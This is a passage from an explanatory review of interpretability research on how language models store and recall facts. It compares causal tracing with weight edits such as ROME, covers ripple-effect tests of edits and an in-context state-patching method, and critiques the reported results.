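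Nearly all edits outside the last layer succeeded, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model answer correctly when noise obscures the subject. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variance, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The connection was strongest for the noisy-subject task, which is the most similar to tracing.

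Hase and colleagues argue that tracing identifies where states carry information about a fact in a normal run, whereas editing identifies where an intervention can change the answer. They therefore do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Because information accumulates over many layers, an edit in one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so. They find this puzzling, citing evidence that swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages it. Meng and colleagues based their similar conjecture on a study that found the opposite.

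Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their minimal layer paths. If a model needs several steps to recall a fact, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, wherever the fact is stored. In their example, changing layer 4's output for Angela Merkel also changes layer 8's input. They have not tested this explanation with edits, and it fits edits to early layers better than edits to late ones, because the main paths in their models usually ended in early layers. If GPT-J is similar, an edit in layer 21 must overwrite a finished result instead of a step towards it.

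ROME's success in layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J is surprising, because Agarwal's swaps of the subject's state rarely worked in late layers. The two experiments used different models and different interventions. A swap inserts a state that the model produced itself, whereas ROME searches for any vector that gives the desired answer, including vectors the model would never produce.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used a probe to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads had little effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each sufficient on their own. Truthfulness is not a single fact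 like a capital, but the experiment suggests that a successful factual edit is evidence of where a fact is stored only if equally well-optimized edits fail elsewhere.

More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing and editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across LLaDA's layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked beyond the layers that tracing identified. Both correlations are across layers, so even the high one does not show that tracing can predict the best layer to edit for a particular fact. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces formulas and verbal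 descriptions of rules to earlier layers than instances of those rules, and groups the layers to edit accordingly.

### What else should change

Checking whether a model gives the new answer to one question is a limited test of an edit. If an edit made capital(France) return "Berlin", every computation that calls this function should use the new value, and other functions of France should be unaffected. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) turns such expectations into six tests, four of which apply to the France example.

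| Test | Question after the edit | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Capital of the French Republic | Berlin |
| Composition with the new object | River through the capital of France | Spree |
| Composition from another subject | Capital of the country where the Louvre is | Berlin |
| Relation specificity | Currency of France | Euro, as before |

The other two tests are logical generalization and preservation. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, logical generalization requires the model to recall Prince as that man's brother too, and preservation requires it to still recall Prince's existing siblings.

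Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had changed the intended answer, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Accuracy on questions that used aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. ROME in GPT-2 XL scored much lower on the other tests, with about 38% on each kind of composition and 26.5% on logical generalization.

The composition scores suggest that ROME changes one route to an answer rather than the value that every call returns. When a question mentions the Louvre but not France, the model may never form the state that ROME used as its key. It may also have a shortcut from the Louvre to Paris, like the one Lindsey and colleagues found from Dallas to Austin. In either case, the model could still give the old answer after the edit.

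ROME scored 37.6% on relation specificity, so most of the model's correct answers to other questions about the subject became wrong. Meng and colleagues' test with similar subjects could not reveal this, because it kept the relation and changed the subject. The damage makes sense because ROME's key does not distinguish a question about France's capital from one about its currency. The new value therefore affects both answers, and the search for that value does little to preserve the one about currency.

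Later studies describe the same weakness. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) reports that edits at the subject's last token often change every fact linked to the subject. One alternative it describes, RETS, edits at the relation's last token and adds constraints for the subject. Without such constraints, editing one country's capital there would probably also change the capitals the model recalls for other countries. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that editing methods become much less effective when they change two facts about the same person. The methods' success fell as the number of edits per subject rose, while facts about neighbouring subjects were unaffected.

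These failures show that subject-based edits are a poor test of whether a relation is separable. Wang and Xu could swap relations with over 90% accuracy, and Huang and colleagues partly separated the attributes of a city. The model may therefore keep facts about a subject more distinct than ROME does.

The best scores in Cohen and colleagues' tests came from a method that does not change the model's weights. They stated the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in a 20-billion-parameter model and by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. A model can therefore follow the consequences of a new fact without any change to what it has stored.

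### Overwriting "Paris" in the context

Wang and Xu also edit through the prompt, but they alter the model's states as it reads the new fact. Suppose the prompt begins "The capital of France is Berlin" and then asks for France's capital. When the model reaches "is" in the first sentence, it has not yet read "Berlin", so it predicts "Paris". Wang and Xu suggest that this prediction conflicts with the next word and leads the model to return to its original answer. Their method removes the conflict in three steps:

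1. Run the model on the false statement and average its states at "Berlin" over layers 0 to 14.
2. Run the statement again, replacing the late-layer states at "is" with this average.
3. Keep the altered statement as context and ask the question normally.

They tested this on 3,000 altered facts with two measures that Meng and colleagues had used for ROME. The efficacy score is the share of cases in which the new object is more probable than the original. The efficacy magnitude is the average of P(new object) − P(original object).

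| Form of the new fact | Score, text only | Score, with patch | Magnitude, text only | Magnitude, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Berlin. | 0.171 | 0.664 | 0.058 | 0.286 |
| Given France, its capital is Berlin. | 0.143 | 0.657 | 0.132 | 0.314 |
| Question and answer | 0.192 | 0.685 | 0.231 | 0.381 |

With no new fact in the prompt, the score was 0 and the magnitude was −0.230. The patch raised the score by about 0.5 in all three formats. We would expect this if the late states at "is" hold a return value that the model can use at later words and an experimenter can overwrite. The method also avoids one weakness of ROME, since it copies a vector from the model's own states instead of searching for one that works. Unlike the object swaps, it does not replace the state from which the model predicts the answer, so success is not automatic.

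However, the inserted vector is not a return value as Wang and Xu use the term, because it comes from early layers at a word the model has read, not from late layers where the model has computed an answer. A closer test of their theory would use the late-layer states at "is" in "The capital of Germany is". The patch also removes "Paris" and adds a second copy of "Berlin" to the context at the same time. Replacing the states with a neutral vector would show whether removing the conflict is enough, but Wang and Xu report no such control.

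Even a successful patch leaves capital(France) unchanged. The model can still recall "Paris" from the words in the real question, and the altered context then has to outweigh that recall. The result is at least as much about how a model resolves conflicts between its memory and its prompt as about how it recalls a fact.

The low scores without the patch also need an explanation, since Hernandez and colleagues' misleading prompts almost always kept GPT-J from giving the true answer. Those prompts repeated each falsehood, whereas Wang and Xu stated it once. According to their appendix, Wang and Xu also asked the question in a randomly chosen format, so their models could not always copy the answer from an identical sentence. Still, adding "Imagine that" might have improved the baseline considerably.

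For the question-and-answer format without the patch, Wang and Xu report a magnitude of 0.231 and a score of 0.192, which is impossible under their stated definitions. The magnitude can't exceed the score, because a case adds at most 1 to the magnitude when the model prefers the new object and nothing positive when it doesn't. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong, or Wang and Xu calculated them differently from how they describe. They also don't state which of their two models produced the results.

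About a third of the edits fail even with the patch. Wang and Xu acknowledge that accuracy needs to improve and suggest that rewriting the states does not fully capture the original knowledge. They do not compare their method with ROME or MEMIT, and they do not test unrelated facts or the consequences of an edit. Cohen and colleagues' questions would help here, because a patch that only makes "Berlin" more likely could also produce "Berlin" when the model is asked for France's largest city.
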